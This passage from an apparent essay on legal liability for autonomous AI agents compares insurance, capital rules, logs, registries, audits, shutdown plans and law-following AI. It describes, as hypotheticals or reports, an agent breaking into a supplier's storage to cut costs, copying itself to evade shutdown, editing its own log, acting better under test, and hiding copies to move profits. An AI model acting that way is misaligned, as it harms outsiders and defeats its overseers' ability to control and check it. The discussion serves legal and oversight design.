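| Assets at stake | Organisation's expected loss | Is the $20,000 filter worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $5,000 | No |
| $2 million | $20,000 | It makes no difference |
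| $5 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |

Dividing the assets among several companies, as Carlton did with his taxis, makes the problem worse. Limited assets also encourage activities that shouldn't take place at all. A project that earns $30,000 a year but costs other people $100,000 in expected harm looks profitable to an organisation that expects to lose only $5,000 itself.

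The calculation assumes that the organisation cares only about money. A board that values its archive at $3 million would treat a 1% chance of losing it as a $30,000 cost and buy the filter. An AI manager wouldn't necessarily be more careful than a board. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to take precautions to protect their company's resources, but a manager that responded perfectly to that incentive would skip this filter.

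### Four ways to raise the stakes

The first remedy is to require minimum capital. In this example, a minimum slightly above $2 million would make the filter worthwhile, but only $10 million would cover the loss. A smaller minimum, such as the one Delaware might set for AICs, could leave most of the problem unsolved. A high minimum would exclude most small projects, including harmless ones, because the money has to sit idle.

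Compulsory insurance leaves less money idle. Without the filter, a policy that covers the full $10 million would cost at least $100,000 a year. If the insurer charges almost nothing to an organisation that has the filter, buying the $20,000 filter saves about $80,000 overall. But the policy has to be large enough to make the filter worth buying. With only $1 million of cover, the fair premium is $10,000 and the organisation still bears an expected loss of $5,000, so the filter would save $15,000, less than its price.

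The discount also depends on the insurer knowing whether the filter works. Some participants at the workshop O'Keefe and colleagues describe doubted that insurers would know. Cyber insurance, which covers similar risks, doesn't seem to have made companies improve their security much. If the premium is the same with or without the filter, insurance pays the victim but gives the organisation no reason to be careful.

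Delaware's draft makes insurance optional. It also requires an AIC to reimburse its member for most costs of being sued as the member, so some of the company's money could pay its owner's legal fees. The draft presumes that an AI agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts, which could give insurers grounds to deny coverage, because liability policies commonly exclude intended harm.

Naming a responsible human, as Argentina's bill reportedly requires, raises the combined expected loss only from $5,000 to $8,000 if that person has $300,000 in savings. The threat of bankruptcy or prosecution may have more effect than this increase suggests, but only if the person can stop the agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing a human who had no practical way to prevent the harm deters nobody and may be unfair. An organisation could also hire someone with few assets to take the blame.

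The last remedy is to hold whoever released the system liable for the whole loss. A developer with enough money to pay would bear the full expected harm of $100,000 from one customer, so it has reason to insist on the filter. If it has 10,000 customers with the same risk, it faces $1 billion a year in expected claims. It would have to build in the protection, charge each customer another $100,000 or refuse to let its model run unsupervised.

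Liability can apply even without proof of fault, which lawyers call strict liability. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if people can't manage the risk of being held liable or insure against it. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues mentions a milder proposal, which would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. That requires accident statistics, which hardly exist for archive-keeping agents.

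Holding the developer that releases a system liable gives the best incentive when that developer is rich and identifiable, because it can build safeguards that a small foundation can't. This does nothing about an anonymous founder running a modified copy of a freely available model. Insurance could work for such systems if hosting providers and banks refused uninsured customers.

### Logs, registries and audits

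Money paid afterwards doesn't bring back the medicines, so someone has to notice the agent's behaviour early. An action log, usually kept by the host organisation, can reveal unusual payments, connections and commands. It fails if nobody reads it or if the agent can edit it. The log is much harder to falsify if it is on a separate server where the agent can add entries but not delete them.

An organisation may also prefer to log little, because a complete log would help the storage company prove negligence. Under Delaware's draft, the member can see all of an AIC's records, and the sandbox administrator can share any it has obtained with other state agencies, federal agencies and foreign regulators. The draft gives an injured outsider no similar right, so the storage company would have to sue first and ask the court for the records. Participants must promptly report "adverse events", but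 they can report only those they notice.

A registry connects an agent to a responsible person. Blycha and colleagues propose one that ties every AI system's record to at least one identified legal person and includes a way to revoke the system's authority. Arbel and colleagues propose an A-corp registry for the same purpose, and the company could cancel an agent's permission. A government or an independent body would run the registry, and banks and suppliers would do most of the checking.

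This would detect an agent that claims authority it doesn't have. It fails if the key is stolen or the registered owner is a front for somebody else. It also works only if someone asks for identification. The archive's agent never identified itself to the storage company, and cancelling its registration wouldn't have stopped the software from running.

Outside auditors can find what the organisation has missed or concealed. They should compare the agent's log with bank statements and the hosting provider's records, try to make the agent exceed its limits, and test whether the shutdown procedure works. The organisation normally chooses and pays its auditor, which is a reason for a regulator or insurer to approve the choice. An annual audit can be out of date the next day if the organisation changes the model. An AI system may behave better when it recognises a test, so auditors also need records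 of its ordinary work.

### Who can switch it off

An alarm is useless unless someone can suspend the agent. Several parties may have that power. The board can close the hosting account, the provider can cut off the server, the developer can block access to its model, and a court can order any of them to act. If Delaware's sandbox administrator ordered a suspension, the participant could appeal only to the sandbox committee, not to a court.

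An agent may keep running after the board orders it to stop. If it has copied itself to another server, for example, closing the first account leaves the copy running. The board should therefore keep the administrator's password and its own key to the wallet, and practise the shutdown a few times a year. A successful drill is better evidence that the board can stop the agent than the sworn statement Delaware would require from applicants.

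In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authorised scope, according to WHYY and others. A limit written only in a charter or a prompt therefore can't be relied on to stop an agent. A court can use the written limit to judge the humans, but only a technical barrier that the agent couldn't change, such as the network filter, would have kept the agent out of the cold store. The reports also make it harder for a board to claim that it reasonably trusted the written limit.

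### When the founder dies or the model disappears

An agent can continue paying its bills for years after the last person who understands it has died. Delaware's draft deals with this only partly. The AIC dissolves when its member dies or, if the member is a company, when that company dissolves or goes bankrupt. The former member's legal representative "may" then wind up the AIC, but doesn't have to, and the draft doesn't say who must switch off the software in the meantime.

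A better plan is to make the agent's permission expire. The wallet could stop paying unless a director renews the agent's key every 30 days, so spending would stop within a month if the director died. A second person also needs the hosting password and written instructions, perhaps through a lawyer. The plan fails if only the founder had the keys or if renewal is automatic.

When a developer withdraws a model, the agent may stop in the middle of its work, or the hosting software may switch to a newer model that nobody has tested with the wallet. The switch is more dangerous because everything appears to work normally. The board should freeze payments when the model changes, test the replacement with a small budget, and restore the full limits only after reading the log of that test. The developer's notice of withdrawal is the main warning, so it should go to more than one person.

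### Systems that lose their owner

If these plans fail, an agent may go on earning and spending with no identifiable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives three ways this could happen. Someone could lose track of a system, as with a pet that has no tag. An AI system could create another without leaving a record that links the two. Or an owner could hide their connection to a system to avoid taxes and lawsuits.

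Fagan would use old property law to decide who owns an autonomous system. If anyone can trace the system to its creator, the creator should own it under the doctrine of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. The creator would also own systems that its AI made without instructions. If an untraceable system sits on a firm's private server, the firm should own it for a similar reason. If it runs on a large cloud service, whoever first gains decrypted access to it should own it, much as a hunter owns a wild animal after catching it. The new owner would then pay the taxes and bear the liability.

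When catching the system would cost more than the system is worth, Fagan suggests that governments or charities offer a bounty. He thinks declaring the government the default owner would only delay the capture, since the government would still have to catch the system to control it and would have no rivals to make it hurry.

A race to capture these systems has problems. Nobody would claim a system worth $300,000 if a $10 million debt came with it. The finder would need protection from old claims, but that protection would leave the storage company unpaid. Fagan acknowledges that the law would have to permit break-ins that are now crimes. A bounty hunter could also easily mistake someone's private system for an abandoned one, and a dishonest founder could release a system anonymously and then collect the bounty for catching it. A licensed team working under a court order would be slower but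 much safer.

Fagan doesn't think legal personhood solves the problem. A system that could own property and owe tax might create untraceable copies to do its work and secretly send it the profits, just as a human owner might. LoPucki warns about companies that copy themselves, which raise the same difficulty because catching one copy leaves the others free.

### Should the AI system itself refuse?

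All these measures rely on somebody outside the agent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the agent itself refuse to break the law. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to its user only within the law, rejecting both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones.

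The archive's agent had a lawful order to cut costs. A law-following agent would have recognised the break-in as a crime and looked for a cheaper supplier instead. This safeguard would work even if the organisation had no money, so it avoids the judgment-proof problem.

The proposal has a basis in the law of human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes agents have their own duty to follow the law and remain accountable when they break it. Software can't be sent to prison as a human agent can, so its duty has to be enforced mainly through its design.

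Under older proposals of this kind, programmers would have had to translate each law into code. Language models can read statutes directly, and they have improved quickly at legal reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an agent that passes law exams may still commit a break-in that it can recognize as illegal.

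Some laws are also poorly suited to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on intent, and that acts that are harmless when humans do them may be harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. An agent could therefore follow every existing rule and still do damage. Too much obedience also causes problems. Legislators wrote many rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively, so an agent that refused every request involving a technical violation might be useless. It might also learn to refuse some groups of people more often than others.

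Finally, someone has to check that an agent follows the law, and a founder with a freely available model may be able to train it to stop doing so. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues present their idea as a complement to liability, which seems right. An agent's refusal could have saved the medicines, but once they have spoiled, the storage company still needs a defendant who can pay.

### Four structures compared

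The table applies the $10 million loss to four structures. The personhood row is the least certain because it depends on a statute that nobody has passed.

| Structure | Who pays? | Who sees the records? | Who can stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The foundation, up to its assets and insurance; a founder or director only for their own fault | The board; usually a supervisor or attorney general who investigates; a court in a lawsuit | The board, or a court; in some countries the supervisor |
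| Memberless LLC | The company, up to its assets; the founder if negligent and still findable | Whoever administers the server; a court in a lawsuit | The hosting provider or model developer; the state can dissolve the company, but that doesn't switch off the software |
| Delaware AIC (draft) | The company; the member for its own fault, under an exception to the shield, or through the duty to add capital | The member; the sandbox administrator on request; a court in a lawsuit | The member, the administrator or the Court of Chancery |
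| AI system as a legal person | The AI system, from its own assets and any insurance; its maker if the statute preserves claims against makers | Whoever the statute names; a court in a lawsuit | A court, perhaps only after hearing the system's lawyer; in practice, whoever runs its servers |
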